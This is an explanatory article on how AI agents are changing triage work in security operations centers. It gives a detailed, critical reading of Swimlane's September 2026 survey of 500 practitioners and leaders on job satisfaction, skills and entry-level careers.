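# AI in security operations centers: the 2026 Swimlane survey on job satisfaction and entry-level work

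## What analysts in a security operations center do, and what AI now does for them

A security operations center, or SOC, is the team that watches an organization's computers and networks for signs of attack and responds when it finds one. Large companies, universities and government agencies often run their own, while other organizations pay an outside firm for the service. Thousands of these centers exist, and no two have quite the same structure, according to *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a guide from MITRE, an American non-profit research company. A typical center has two to ten people, who often have to cover day and night between them, according to *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026). AI software has begun to take over part of their work. In September 2026 Swimlane, a company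 that sells such software, published a survey of 500 people in the field about how this has affected them.

### Alerts, and why most of them are harmless

An alert is an automatic warning from a security tool that something may be wrong. Computers, firewalls and mail servers keep logs, which are running records of who signed in, what program ran and which machine contacted which. A SOC usually gathers these logs in one security information and event management (SIEM) platform. According to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), the SIEM compares the logs with a set of rules and a baseline of normal activity, and raises an alert when something looks out of place.

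Many of these rules are meant to catch as much as possible, so they fire constantly. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) collected 1,247 alerts by replaying four days of recorded network activity through a SIEM. Of these, 433 recorded only a successful login to a mail server.

Better rules would help only so much, because attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of a million events belong to an attack. A detector that catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest produces 99 real alerts and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) treats this base-rate problem as a main driver of alert fatigue, in which analysts face so many false alarms that they start to skim or suppress alerts.

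Some harmless alerts come from tools that are working correctly. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 21 practitioners, who distinguished false alarms, where the tool was wrong, from "benign triggers", where the tool correctly detected activity that had a legitimate reason. One analyst had a customer who sold some kind of folding table under the name "drop table". Those words are also a database command for deleting data, which attackers try to slip into websites, so every sale set off an alert. The SOC could not switch the rule off because it might catch a real attack. A more common case, which Moosmann and colleagues used in their study, is a company's own scheduled scan of its machines for weak spots, which looks like an intruder searching for a way in. An analyst can dismiss the alert at once if they know which machine runs the scan, but otherwise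 they have reason to worry.

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analyzed 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 at a supercomputing center in Illinois, whose nine-person SOC received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. About 49% were benign triggers and at least 27% were attacks that failed. Only 0.01% had any connection to a successful attack. This was one research network, unusually open to outsiders, and a bank's proportions would surely differ. From 2020 a router handled some of the alerts automatically, for instance by blocking the address they came from, so the nine staff did not read them all.

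### From Tier 1 to Tier 3

Triage is the first look at an alert. The analyst either closes the alert or escalates it to a more senior colleague. In *'Give Me Structure'*, Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023) list four kinds of information used in this decision: whether the alert concerns anything the SOC is supposed to watch, whether other alerts surround it, what the affected computer has been doing, and whether there are signs that an attack succeeded.

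Tier 1 analysts, who are typically junior, do the triage. Tier 2 investigates what they escalate. Tier 3 handles the hardest incidents, reconstructs what intruders did, and searches for intruders that no alert has caught, which is called threat hunting. Tier 1 analysts typically have little or no authority to act against a suspected attack themselves, according to *Ask Me Anything* (2017), which describes an analyst's working day.

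Tier 1 analysts can close an alert themselves. Tsegai and colleagues point out that a closed alert may get no further review, so an attack that Tier 1 dismisses can continue unseen. But escalating every alert would only move the overload to the next tier, and escalation doesn't guarantee a response. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that when attackers broke into the American retailer Target in 2013, a new detection tool flagged their malware. The company's SOC in Bangalore picked up the alarm and escalated it to the SOC in Minneapolis, which ignored it.

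### One phishing email, by hand

In phishing, an attacker sends a message while posing as a trustworthy sender to get the reader to give up a password or open a harmful file. Suppose an employee receives an email that appears to come from the company's file-sharing service, with a link to an unpaid invoice. The employee reports the email as suspicious. The report creates an alert, which a Tier 1 analyst takes from the queue.

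Microsoft publishes a playbook, a written procedure, for what happens next. The analyst gets the original message and finds its Message-ID, a unique label in the technical header, then uses it to search the mail system's records for when the message arrived, who else received it, and whether the filters blocked it. The analyst also checks the link and any attachment, usually by looking up their reputation and opening them in a sandbox, an isolated computer where they can do no harm. The next step is to find out whether any recipients clicked the link or typed in a password. If someone did, the sign-in records may show a stranger using the account.

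The alert usually turns out to be harmless. Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Gets New AI Features to Enhance SOC Operations* cites Microsoft's figures that 90% of the emails people report as phishing are harmless, and that an analyst can need up to 30 minutes to confirm this for a single email. Microsoft sells a product that shortens this work, so it has no reason to understate these figures. The analyst records the checks and the reason for the verdict in a case note, closes the alert and takes the next one.

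But suppose this link leads to a fake login page, and one of the 14 people who received the email has entered a password. The analyst writes up the evidence and escalates the case, and Tier 2 usually takes over. It removes the message from every mailbox, resets the account, ends any open sessions and blocks the sender and the site. It also checks what the intruder did in the account, for example whether they set up a rule that forwards mail to an outside address. At the end of the shift, the Tier 1 analyst reports what is resolved and what is still open, and hands over to the next team.

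### Playbooks, assistants and agents

SOCs were automating parts of this routine long before language models. The older tools, sold as security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR), carry out playbooks that people have written in advance. Splunk's *Playbook Series* describes a 15-step playbook for phishing that includes looking up a file's reputation, opening the file in a sandbox and searching for copies of it on other machines. In a similar playbook, Palo Alto Networks' *Phishing Alerts Investigation*, an analyst must give initial approval before anything happens. These tools are fast and predictable, but they can only follow the branches written into the playbook and can't devise a new step if those leave a case unclear. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a badly configured tool can also mistake ordinary behavior for an attack and cut off people who are trying to work.

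Assistants answer questions that an analyst asks in plain English, such as which computers an account has signed in to today, so the analyst doesn't have to write a search in the SIEM's query language. *Ask Me Anything* presented an early version in 2017. Today's assistants run on large language models and can do much more, including summarizing an incident and drafting a playbook, as Ndichu and colleagues note. The analyst still chooses every question and makes every decision.

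An AI SOC agent is software built on a language model, with access to the SOC's search tools. When an alert comes in, the agent starts investigating without being asked. It runs a search, uses the result to choose the next one, and continues until it reaches a verdict. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) describes an industry moving beyond question-and-answer chatbots and toward such agents. Some products do more than reach a verdict. In February, Swimlane (2026) announced an agent that drafts a plan for both investigation and response, offers it for optional human review, and turns it into a playbook that can run immediately. Here an agent writes the playbook that conventional automation then executes, so the categories overlap in practice.

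### The same email with an agent

Microsoft sells an agent for cases like the reported invoice. According to Microsoft's documentation, the employee's report triggers the agent directly. The agent assigns the alert to itself and tags the incident so that analysts can see it is working on it. It analyzes the wording of the email, opens links and files in a sandbox, examines screenshots, checks records of known threats and searches the organization's other security data. Then it gives a verdict, with a plain-language explanation and a diagram of the steps it took.

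If the agent classifies the email as harmless, it closes the alert itself. If it classifies the email as phishing, it leaves the incident open for an analyst, having already done most of the lookups and written something close to a case note. The analyst still has to check that the verdict makes sense, investigate further and contain the damage, which in the example means dealing with the stolen password.

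An analyst can also overrule the agent by changing the classification and giving a reason. This affects later cases only if the analyst chooses to teach the agent, which turns the comment into a "lesson" that the analyst can inspect before saving. Lessons can record facts that analysts used to have to remember, such as Microsoft's example that email from benefits providers must come from one particular domain.

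By 2026 Microsoft had renamed the product and extended it, in preview, to some alerts about cloud systems and user accounts, though teaching it still worked only for email. The new alerts included ones for an attacker trying common passwords across many accounts.

An analyst will see any email the agent wrongly classifies as phishing and can correct the mistake, but no one has to look at an attack it wrongly classifies as harmless. Someone therefore needs to review closed cases from time to time, as Patricia Titus of the security company Abnormal AI points out in Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026). In the same article, Brett Candon of Dropzone AI, which also sells to SOCs, describes junior staff as "tier-1.5 analysts" who supervise and audit the AI's investigations from their first day. Yonni Shelmerdine of Vega Security adds that no agent can search logs a company has thrown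 away to save on storage, and an engineer has to fix that.

People also keep the decisions that could hurt the business. Kessel, who has worked in security for more than 20 years, lists four in the opinion piece *Why This is the Year Roles Start to Re-Platform*: isolating systems, restoring services, notifying regulators and bringing in senior management. Disconnecting a hospital's server, for example, may stop an intruder but also halt a surgery, and the evidence in the logs isn't enough to decide whether to do it.

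### Routine cases as training

Tier 1 triage has also trained junior analysts, though no playbook mentions this. Zorz (2026) describes in *Many expect AI in the SOC to make entry jobs harder* how a junior analyst works through the same phishing lure dozens of times, writes much the same note each time, and eventually learns what normal looks like, which they need to know before they can spot what is abnormal.

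"Normal" here means normal for one organization. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) cites an earlier simulation by Ben-Asher and Gonzalez in which general security expertise helped people judge alerts, but knowledge of the specific network helped more. The practitioners whom Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed agreed. One recalled his team puzzling over a surge of strange traffic from a new security tool that colleagues had installed without telling them. Analysts can't learn that sort of thing from a textbook or bring it with them from another company.

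Much of this knowledge is never written down. Kersten and colleagues quote an earlier study's view that the more expert SOC work is "nearly impossible" to understand "without doing the job". Moosmann and colleagues showed six real cases to 12 analysts at a European SOC and asked them to judge each one and explain why. The analysts' verdicts were right 83% of the time, but their explanations only 39%. This fits the idea of a skill that people learn by repetition and can't easily put into words. Luck may also explain part of the gap, since guessing "true" or "false" would be right half the time.

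Analysts can get better at triage by following written guidance as well as through practice. Kersten and colleagues developed a four-stage written method with senior analysts and tested it with ten Tier 1 analysts. Those who used it were 2.5 times more likely to assess an alert correctly, so at least some of what experienced analysts know can be written down.

Still, analysts have learned the trade through practice. Kessel calls log triage, alert validation and basic investigation the "traditional apprenticeship layer", and AI agents now take on these tasks. Titus, in Infosecurity Magazine, agrees that Tier 1 is where new analysts "cut their teeth", but expects them to learn the basics faster by analyzing investigations the AI has already done.

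## The Swimlane survey: who was asked and what they answered

Swimlane published its survey on 30 September 2026 under the title *The New SOC Career Ladder*. The figures below come from press accounts, which mostly paraphrase the survey's questions. *AI Boosts SOC Analyst Capacity but Limits Skill Development* (Muncaster, 2026) gives the fullest account. *SOC staffers generally pleased with AI's impact, but worries remain* (Geller, 2026) appeared on the trade site Cybersecurity Dive, and Kitson (2026) reprinted it for Irish readers as *SOC staff generally pleased with AI's impact, but worries remain*. Zorz adds several results, mainly on which respondents were happiest.

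### The 500 respondents

Swimlane polled 500 security leaders and practitioners in the United States and the United Kingdom during August and September, all at organizations that already used AI. The leaders manage security operations, and the practitioners do the daily work. Swimlane did not pair the two groups within the same organizations, so leaders and practitioners were generally describing different workplaces.

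Press accounts of the new survey don't name a polling firm. For its previous survey, in February and March, Swimlane (2026) used the market research firm Sapio Research, which sent invitations by email and collected answers online from 500 IT and security decision-makers at American and British companies with at least 1,000 employees. Two earlier Swimlane surveys, one in June and July 2025 and one in October 2025, had the same design. The new survey is the same size and covers the same two countries, but it also includes practitioners, whose own work AI is changing.

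Muncaster and Kitson don't say how many of the 500 respondents were leaders, but two results allow a guess. Overall, 47% of respondents named "greater capacity" as one of the two biggest effects of AI. Kitson reports that 52% of leaders and 36% of practitioners said they could manage more security activities. If these results describe the same answer, about 69% of the sample were leaders, or between 63% and 75% allowing for rounding. Most of the people answering questions about the analyst's career would then have been managing analysts. This inference relies on rounded figures and fails if the two answers came from different questions.

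### Satisfaction and skills

Of all respondents, 88% said AI had improved their job satisfaction. Kitson suggests this matters to employers partly because burnout is making many security workers think about leaving, and AI could lighten their workload.

Swimlane also asked its 500 respondents how AI was affecting their security skills. About 310 (62%) said it was helping them develop those skills, while about 120 (24%) said it was limiting their ability to do so. The two groups were about equally likely to be more satisfied with their jobs, at 92% of those who said AI helped their skills and 91% of those who said it limited them.

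The two groups together make up 86% of the sample. If they answered a single question, the other 14%, about 70 people, said that AI had done neither or that they didn't know. About 440 people in the whole sample reported higher satisfaction, and about 394 of them were in the two larger groups. That leaves 46 of the 70, or around 65%, though rounding could move that figure several points either way. Still, the least satisfied people seem to have been those who noticed no effect on their skills. Perhaps they had little contact with the AI, so it changed neither their skills nor their satisfaction.

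Swimlane claims in its own headline that satisfaction rises "for 91%", but the figure for all respondents is 88%. In the press accounts, 91% appears only as the figure for the roughly 120 respondents who said AI was limiting their skills. Swimlane may have taken the number from that group or from another that the press accounts do not mention.

"Skills" can also mean more than one thing here. Nearly six in ten respondents said AI had created new opportunities for SOC staff to practise strategic decision-making. An analyst who used to read email headers all day and now helps decide whether to take a server offline has lost one kind of practice and gained another. They could truthfully have said that AI was helping their skills or limiting them.

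Cody Cornell, chief executive of Swimlane, which sells the automation, accepts that something is lost when routine work is automated. Muncaster quotes him as saying that this work "has also been one of the ways analysts learn the fundamentals". Zorz raises the same concern about the junior analyst and the phishing lure.

### Getting into the profession

Forty-seven percent of respondents expected AI to make the profession harder to enter. Muncaster breaks this figure down into 37% who expected higher requirements for entry-level roles and 10% who expected fewer opportunities for junior analysts to gain experience.

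Higher requirements keep beginners from being hired, for instance if an employer that used to train graduates from scratch starts asking for two years of investigations. Fewer opportunities to gain experience affect beginners who do get hired, who might find that the AI has already closed the cases they would have learned from. The two problems can also reinforce each other. Zorz describes the result as a squeeze, in which employers ask more of applicants while the practice that used to help people meet the standard disappears.

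The largest group, 41% of respondents, expected new specialized roles in AI oversight, validation and orchestration. These roles involve watching what the AI does, checking its verdicts and coordinating several AI tools. Only 1%, about five people, expected the analyst's career path to stay largely as it is.

These shares add up to 89%, which suggests that each person could choose only one answer. If so, at most 11% chose the remaining option Zorz mentions, that traditional roles would simply shrink, which fits her report that only a small share did. Geller's article nonetheless introduces the survey with the claim that AI is likely to eliminate some entry-level roles, which is stronger than what most respondents said.

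If respondents had to choose one answer, the 47% may understate how many expect entry to get harder. Some of the 41% who said AI will create oversight jobs may also expect beginners to struggle to get in, since checking an AI's investigation seems to require experience that beginners lack. But employers could make oversight the new first job, as Brett Candon of Dropzone AI expects with his "tier-1.5 analysts", in which case the 41% were describing a new way into the field. The published answers don't show which the respondents had in mind.

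### What changed in the working day

Kitson reports that more than four in ten respondents said AI had cut the time they spent investigating known threat patterns. About a third said it had sped up writing remediation recommendations, the steps for repairing the damage. A similar share said it saved them time reviewing and triaging alerts.

In the fake invoice case, looking for the usual signs of a stolen password would be investigation of a known pattern, and "Reset the account, end the open sessions and block the site" would be a remediation recommendation. Only a third reported saving time on triage, which is a little surprising because that is the work vendors most often promise to take over. Part of the reason may be the number of leaders in the sample, since managers who don't triage alerts can't save time on it. Analysts may also be spending the saved time on checking the AI's work.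 Zorz reports that they now spend more of their day reviewing what the AI has produced, and someone who has gone from triaging alerts to checking an AI's triage may not feel that the task is much shorter.

Thirty-five percent said they had more time to investigate complex threats, and the same share said they could focus more on strategic work or work with other departments. The 47% who named greater capacity, meaning that the same staff can handle more, chose it as one of the two biggest effects. If the two 35% figures come from the same question, they also count only people who ranked the effect in their top two. In that case, the 65% who didn't choose more time for complex threats might well have had it but thought two other effects were bigger.

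Muncaster also reports that 43% spent less time on repetitive work and more on broader responsibilities. According to Geller's summary, Swimlane's report presents this shift as the general direction of the field. But 88% were more satisfied, so at least 45% of all respondents were happier with their jobs without reporting this shift. Something else must account for their satisfaction, possibly a shorter queue, fewer night calls or the interest of a new tool, but the published figures don't show which.

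Kitson quotes Swimlane as saying that analysts now take on "validating evidence, handling exceptions and making higher-impact decisions". Validating evidence means checking that the logs support the AI's verdict. Exceptions are cases the AI can't settle, such as a login that looks foreign because an employee is traveling. Higher-impact decisions, such as isolating a system the business depends on, are the kind Kessel wants people to keep making.

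### Catching a wrong recommendation

This checking is useful only if analysts can tell when the AI is wrong. In the survey, 92% were confident they could identify an "incorrect or incomplete AI recommendation", but Swimlane did not test whether they could. An incomplete recommendation is probably harder to catch than an incorrect one. If the agent resets the stolen password but does not report that the intruder set up a rule forwarding mail to an outside address, everything on the screen is correct, and the analyst has to notice what is missing.

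Most of the people who said AI limited their skills were still confident. If 92% of the sample were confident and 24% said AI limited their skills, then at least 16% must have said both, which is at least about two-thirds of the group with limited skills growth. The two answers are consistent if these people learned the trade before AI arrived and are now adding to their skills more slowly. The combination would be more worrying in someone who started the job last year.

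Asked when they would overrule the AI, 48% of respondents said they would rely on their own judgment if a recommendation conflicted with the available evidence or could disrupt business operations. These are different situations. If the agent calls the invoice email harmless but the sign-in records show a stranger using the account, the analyst has reason to think the AI has the facts wrong. With the hospital's server, the agent could be right about the intruder and the analyst could still refuse to disconnect the machine because doing so could disrupt the hospital's operations.

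Zorz writes that people most often rely on their own judgment when the AI's advice conflicts with the evidence, and that few said they simply go along with the AI unless it is wrong. Most of the other 52% therefore seem to handle the AI's advice in some way other than these two.

Over-reliance was still the most common worry about expanding the use of AI. About one in five respondents named it as their biggest concern, just ahead of exposing sensitive data, so the remaining answers must have been spread over many other concerns. Kitson's wording may also help explain how this worry can coexist with so much confidence. The 92% were judging their own ability to catch a mistake, whereas the people who named over-reliance were worried that their team would rely too much on the AI. Zorz points out that the danger can grow over time, because analysts who rarely have to check the AI's reasoning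 get less practice at spotting when it is wrong.

Mike Lyborg, Swimlane's chief information security officer, thinks the right question is whether analysts have enough information to decide when to trust AI, rather than whether to trust it. In Lyborg's view, analysts need to see how the AI reached a recommendation and what action will follow, and be able to step in before a consequential decision. Lyborg adds that "accountability still belongs with people". These conditions are reasonable, but they are also selling points for Swimlane, which advertises its AI SOC product as offering "full transparency and control".

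### Leaders, large firms and rewritten jobs

Leaders gave more positive answers than practitioners throughout. Among leaders, 74% described AI as extensively deployed across their security operations, compared with 49% of practitioners. The gap on capacity was smaller, at 52% of leaders and 36% of practitioners. According to Zorz, leaders also reported more role redesign and more satisfaction.

Some of this difference could come from people's roles. A leader who has paid for AI tools covering email, cloud systems and user accounts may reasonably call that extensive, while a Tier 1 analyst who uses AI only in the phishing queue would not. But the two groups came from different organizations, so the leaders may also have happened to work at places that used more AI. Swimlane acknowledges this and says the findings do not show leaders and practitioners disagreeing about the same environment.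 It argues that the pattern still matters because leaders often set investment priorities, define success and communicate the results. Swimlane has pressed this point before, titling the report on its February and March survey *The Perception Gap*.

Large gains in satisfaction were also half as common among staff at companies with at least 10,000 employees as at midsize ones. If Swimlane kept the minimum of 1,000 employees from its earlier surveys, "midsize" here means companies that most people would call large. Zorz groups this result with the leaders' answers as a sign that big companies are behind in the transition. That may be right, but large firms could also have had more automation and more specialized jobs to begin with, which would have left less tedium for AI to remove.

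Zorz also reports that about four in ten respondents said their organization had redesigned analyst roles, formally rewriting them around higher-value work after AI took over some duties. A similar share said that duties had drifted without any formal change. For example, an analyst might begin checking the AI's verdicts after it starts closing harmless phishing reports, while the job description still lists triage a year later.

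Among respondents whose organizations had formally redesigned roles, 71% said AI had significantly raised their satisfaction. This figure is not comparable with the 88% for the whole sample, which includes people who reported only a modest improvement. Zorz presents the result as evidence that analysts are happier where roles are written down. A clear job description could well make analysts happier, since it tells them which decisions are theirs and gives them something to cite when they ask for a promotion.

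The link between formal job redesign and satisfaction could also reflect who was in each group. Leaders reported more redesign and more satisfaction than practitioners did, so respondents with formal redesign would include a larger share of leaders and would look happier even if the redesign had no effect. Comparing practitioners with and without a formal redesign would help test this explanation. It would still not show whether redesign made people happier or whether well-run SOCs are more likely to redesign jobs formally.

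### Swimlane's recommendations

The report concludes that the next phase of adoption depends on "workforce design". According to Muncaster, it advises security leaders to make someone formally responsible for overseeing the AI, to track skills and job satisfaction as two separate things, and to give juniors structured practice in judging cases. Cornell likewise wants organizations to rethink training and career paths so that people still learn to tell when the AI is right.

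Formal oversight would mean assigning someone to review the cases the AI has closed and setting aside hours for it, so that the review happens even when the queue is busy.

The advice on measurement follows from the 92% and 91% satisfaction figures. Satisfaction was nearly the same whether people thought AI was building their skills or limiting them, so a manager who asks only about satisfaction will learn nothing about skills. Zorz makes the same argument, noting that a contented analyst might be growing into a senior investigator or just enjoying a lighter workload. Zorz suggests asking analysts about their skills, which would be a start. A SOC could also have them investigate old cases without the AI every few months and compare the results.

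Structured practice for juniors could take a similar form. A new analyst might work through a share of each day's alerts by hand and reach a verdict before seeing the AI's. That would be slower than letting the AI do it, so the recommendation conflicts with what respondents liked about AI. They named greater capacity most often as its effect, and about half of the leaders said they could now manage more security activities. A SOC that has already committed its spare hours to extra work will have to reclaim some of those hours to train its juniors.

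## What the survey's figures can and cannot show

Several headlines about the survey overstate what respondents predicted. Geller opens an article in Cybersecurity Dive by stating that AI is "likely to eliminate some entry-level SOC roles". But Zorz reported that only a small share of respondents expected roles to shrink. Of the 47% who predicted that entry-level jobs would become harder to get, most (37% of all respondents) expected employers to ask more of beginners.

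Beginners can lose out because employers raise the requirements for entry-level jobs or because they offer fewer of them. Suppose a SOC hires ten Tier 1 analysts a year and has always accepted graduates with a certificate. If it starts requiring two years of experience, it may still hire ten people, but a new graduate can't get one of the jobs. If it keeps accepting graduates but hires only five people, half the jobs are gone. An internship that counts as experience would help with the first problem but not the second. Job advertisements would help distinguish the two, since higher requirements would change their wording and a cut in hiring would reduce their number.

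The two can also happen together. An employer with five openings and the usual number of applicants can be selective, so some of the 37% may have expected fewer jobs as well. If each respondent could choose only one answer, the figures don't show how many did. At most, about 21% chose an answer that could mean fewer junior jobs, made up of the 10% who expected fewer chances to gain experience and the 11%, at most, who expected roles to shrink. Geller's prediction may be right, but roughly four in five respondents chose something else. In the version that Kitson reprinted, careers will be harder to enter because machines can do the work more cheaply, but none of the answers that Muncaster lists mentions cost.

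Other headlines have similar problems. Muncaster's headline is that AI "limits skill development", but 24% of respondents held that view, while 62% said AI was helping their skills. Swimlane's own announcement, *As AI Reshapes the SOC Career Ladder, Satisfaction Rises for 91%*, adds that "Entry Gets Harder for Nearly Half". All 500 respondents already worked in the field, so "Nearly Half" refers to those who expected other people to struggle to get in, not to people who were struggling themselves.

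### Margins of error

Even with a well-worded question, another 500 people would have answered a little differently. The usual 95% margin of error for a share p of n people is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With 500 people, the margin is at most 4.4 percentage points, when opinion splits evenly. The true share of the people Swimlane wanted to learn about who expected entry to get harder could therefore be anywhere from about 43% to 51%, compared with 47% in the survey. The margin for the 88% who were more satisfied is 2.8 points.

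Margins of error are wider for smaller groups. Of the roughly 120 people who said AI was limiting their skills, 91% were more satisfied, give or take 5 points. Of the roughly 310 who said AI was helping, 92% were more satisfied, give or take 3 points. The one-point difference has a margin of about 6 points, so the true share could be 7 points higher among those who said AI was helping, or 5 points lower. That range excludes a large difference between the groups but not a modest one.

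The order of the career forecasts is also uncertain. New oversight roles came first at 41% and higher entry requirements second at 37%, but the margin of error on that four-point lead is nearly 8 points.

All these formulas assume a random sample, in which everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. Drawing one would require something like a complete list of SOC staff. For Swimlane's spring survey, Sapio Research instead emailed invitations. Sapio said in an earlier Swimlane release that it has access to 80 million people for opinion polls. That makes it easier to find 500 security staff, but they still decide whether to reply, and the formulas don't account for that decision. If Swimlane recruited people the same way in September, the margins above are best treated as a minimum.

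If people who like AI were twice as likely as others to answer a questionnaire about it, a true satisfaction figure of 79% would come out as 88%. That error is three times the calculated margin of error, and polling 5,000 people instead of 500 would not reduce it. But for a true 50% to come out as 88%, satisfied people would have to be more than seven times as likely to answer, which is hard to believe. So it's fairly safe to conclude that most people in such jobs would say AI has made their work more satisfying, though the exact figure is uncertain.

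### The 14% who named neither effect

One difference in the survey is too large for sampling error to explain easily: the lower satisfaction of the 14% who named neither effect on their skills. If x is the percentage of them who were more satisfied, then:

88 = 0.62 × 92 + 0.24 × 91 + 0.14 × x

The first two products add up to 78.88. That leaves 9.12 for the third, so x is about 65%.

The published figures are rounded to whole numbers, so 88% could mean anything from 87.5% to 88.5%, and the other figures are equally imprecise. Depending on the unrounded figures, x, the share of this group who are satisfied, could be anywhere from 56% to 73%. The range is wide because the group is small, so a half-point change in the overall figure moves x by more than three points. Sampling error adds about 11 points in either direction. But even at 73%, the group's satisfaction rate would be about 18 points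 below everyone else's, and chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large in a random sample.

The calculation depends heavily on the overall figure being 88%. Muncaster gives that figure, and Zorz's "nearly nine in ten" fits it better than the 91% in Swimlane's headline. If 91% were the figure for all respondents, x would be 87%, close enough to the other groups that chance could explain the gap. The calculation also assumes that nobody said AI was both helping and limiting their skills. If everyone in the 24% had also been in the 62%, the figure for the remaining 38% would be about 81%, still lower than for the rest.

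Muncaster and Zorz are right that satisfaction barely differed between the people AI helped and the people it held back. But the 65% figure suggests that satisfaction has some connection to skills, since people who had noticed an effect on their skills, good or bad, were considerably more satisfied than people who hadn't. Lighter use of AI is one possible reason for this gap. Another is that some people tend to tick "no difference" throughout a questionnaire, in which case the gap reflects how they fill in forms more than how they feel about their jobs.

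### Who is missing

Swimlane polled people who had jobs at organizations that used AI, so the survey left out those who had lost such jobs. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *AI is taking cybersecurity jobs at junior and experienced levels alike* that employers are cutting security roles. Departures can raise a team's average satisfaction without making anyone happier. If four people in a team of ten dislike the new tools and two of them leave, the share who like the tools rises from 60% to 75%.

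Leaving out people who lost their jobs probably doesn't overturn the main satisfaction result. Suppose that for every 500 people who kept their jobs, another 50 had lost theirs, and all 50 thought AI had made their work worse. Including them would lower the 88% to 80%.

The missing people matter more for the question of entry. The survey excluded anyone still applying for Tier 1 jobs and getting rejected, and someone who has done that for the past year knows a lot about how hard it is to get in. The leaders in the sample know something about it too, since they often decide what to ask of applicants. A leader who expects higher requirements may be describing a plan, so it would help to know how many of the 37% were leaders rather than practitioners, who are guessing at someone else's plans.

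The survey also leaves out organizations that don't use AI, including any that tried it and gave up, so it has no comparison group. Entry requirements might also be rising at SOCs that don't use AI, perhaps because more graduates are competing for the same jobs. If so, AI would be at most part of the cause.

The mix of respondents also affects the totals. Judging by the capacity figures, about 69% of the sample were leaders, far more than in a normal SOC. Among leaders, 74% described their organization's use of AI as extensive, compared with 49% of practitioners, which averages 66% across that sample. With one leader for every four practitioners, the same answers would average 54%. Leaders were also more satisfied than practitioners, so a more typical mix would lower the 88% satisfaction figure as well.

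### Confidence and redesigned jobs

Swimlane didn't test the 92% who were confident they could spot a bad AI recommendation, and these respondents may have meant different things by that. For example, an analyst who catches half of the AI's mistakes can truthfully say they can spot one.

Experience doesn't necessarily correct overconfidence, because analysts rarely learn about the mistakes they miss. Suppose the AI gives an analyst 20 wrong verdicts in a month and the analyst catches 12. The other eight cases are closed and may never be reviewed. As far as the analyst knows, there were 12 mistakes and they caught all of them. An employer could estimate the share of errors analysts really catch by adding known errors to the queue and counting how many they find.

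Leaders reported both more role redesign and more satisfaction than practitioners, and that alone could produce the link between the two. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 75% of leaders and 45% of practitioners feel much more satisfied, whether or not their roles were redesigned. If leaders make up 85% of the respondents who report a redesign and 58% of everyone else, then 71% of the first group will be much more satisfied, as in the survey, compared with 62% of the second. Redesign would appear to raise satisfaction even though it had no effect.

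Well-run SOCs may also be the ones that redesign jobs, so a company with several SOCs could learn more by redesigning roles at a randomly chosen half of them and comparing the two groups' staff a year later.

### What Swimlane sells

Swimlane sells software that automates much of the work the survey asked about. It launched its AI SOC product in February, calling it a "virtual workforce" that takes on investigation and response. In a March announcement, Swimlane (2026) said it had automated 94% of Tier 1 and Tier 2 alerts during 2025 and was giving customers the capacity of 60,000 analysts. It also said its AI assistant, Hero AI, was resolving 99% of Tier 1 analysts' tasks "without human intervention".

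The 99% figure had been a forecast six months earlier, in September 2025, when Swimlane (2025) quoted Mike Lyborg on a "near-term future" in which AI-driven automation could handle that share of Tier 1 tasks. At the time, Hero AI still needed a person to confirm key actions. Swimlane does not explain in either announcement what counts as a task or how it arrived at 99%. The survey's respondents presumably used many companies' products, so their answers don't test this claim directly, but only about a third of them said AI saved them time on triage.

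If AI did 99% of Tier 1 work, Swimlane's customers would have little reason to hire anyone for Tier 1 and might reasonably worry about where their future senior analysts would come from. Swimlane benefits if buyers believe that automation makes staff happier and that junior analysts will move on to supervising the AI. A sponsor can encourage that belief without falsifying anything, because it chooses the questions, the possible answers and which results to promote. Swimlane also uses other organizations' research in its marketing. Its website offers a survey by the security training organization SANS (2026), with the comment that the findings "point directly at the gaps that AI-powered automation is built to close".

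But Swimlane also published results that make its products harder to sell, including those on limited skills, harder entry into the field and over-reliance on AI. These results deserve somewhat more trust than the favorable ones because they go against Swimlane's interest.

### The spring survey

Swimlane's *The Perception Gap* (2026), based on its February and March survey, also includes some unflattering results. AI had exceeded expectations for 52% of top executives but only 17% of managers. Although Swimlane sells such tools, it advised customers that the opportunity "isn't in adding more tools".

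All 500 respondents to this survey were IT or security decision-makers. Swimlane contrasts the executives with "the practitioners who rely on these tools daily", but its figures compare executives with managers. In September, Swimlane might well have counted many of those managers as leaders.

Swimlane also overstated its spring results in a headline announcing that 87% of security teams had AI and "Only 32% Know How to Use It". The 32% were organizations that applied AI and conventional automation to clearly different tasks. A SOC that knows how to use AI might still deliberately apply both to the same task. For reported phishing emails, for example, a fixed playbook could collect the evidence and an AI agent could assess it.

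Swimlane attributes the workflow bottlenecks at 91% of organizations to the lack of a clear division of labor, but its own figures make that doubtful. Only 9% of organizations had no significant delays. Even if all of them were among the 32% with a clear division of labor, the remaining 23 percentage points, or 72% of the organizations with a clear division, would still have bottlenecks.

Other surveys have also found the gap between senior people and those below them. Swimlane's *Cyber Threat Readiness Report Reveals Alarming Misalignment Between Execs and Security Analysts* reports a 2023 survey of 1,005 people at companies with at least 5,000 employees, run by a different polling firm, Dimensional Research. Digitalisation World's *Exabeam research uncovers AI disconnect between security leaders and practitioners* reports a similar survey of 1,000 people that Sapio ran in 2025 for Exabeam,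 another security software company.

| Survey | Statement | Senior group | Other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimlane, 2023 | The organization handles all its alerts | 70% of executives | 36% of front-line staff |
| Exabeam, 2025 | AI has improved productivity | 71% of executives | 22% of analysts |
| Swimlane, spring 2026 | Very confident in AI's outputs | 67% of top executives | 21% of managers |
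| Swimlane, September 2026 | Use of AI is extensive | 74% of leaders | 49% of practitioners |

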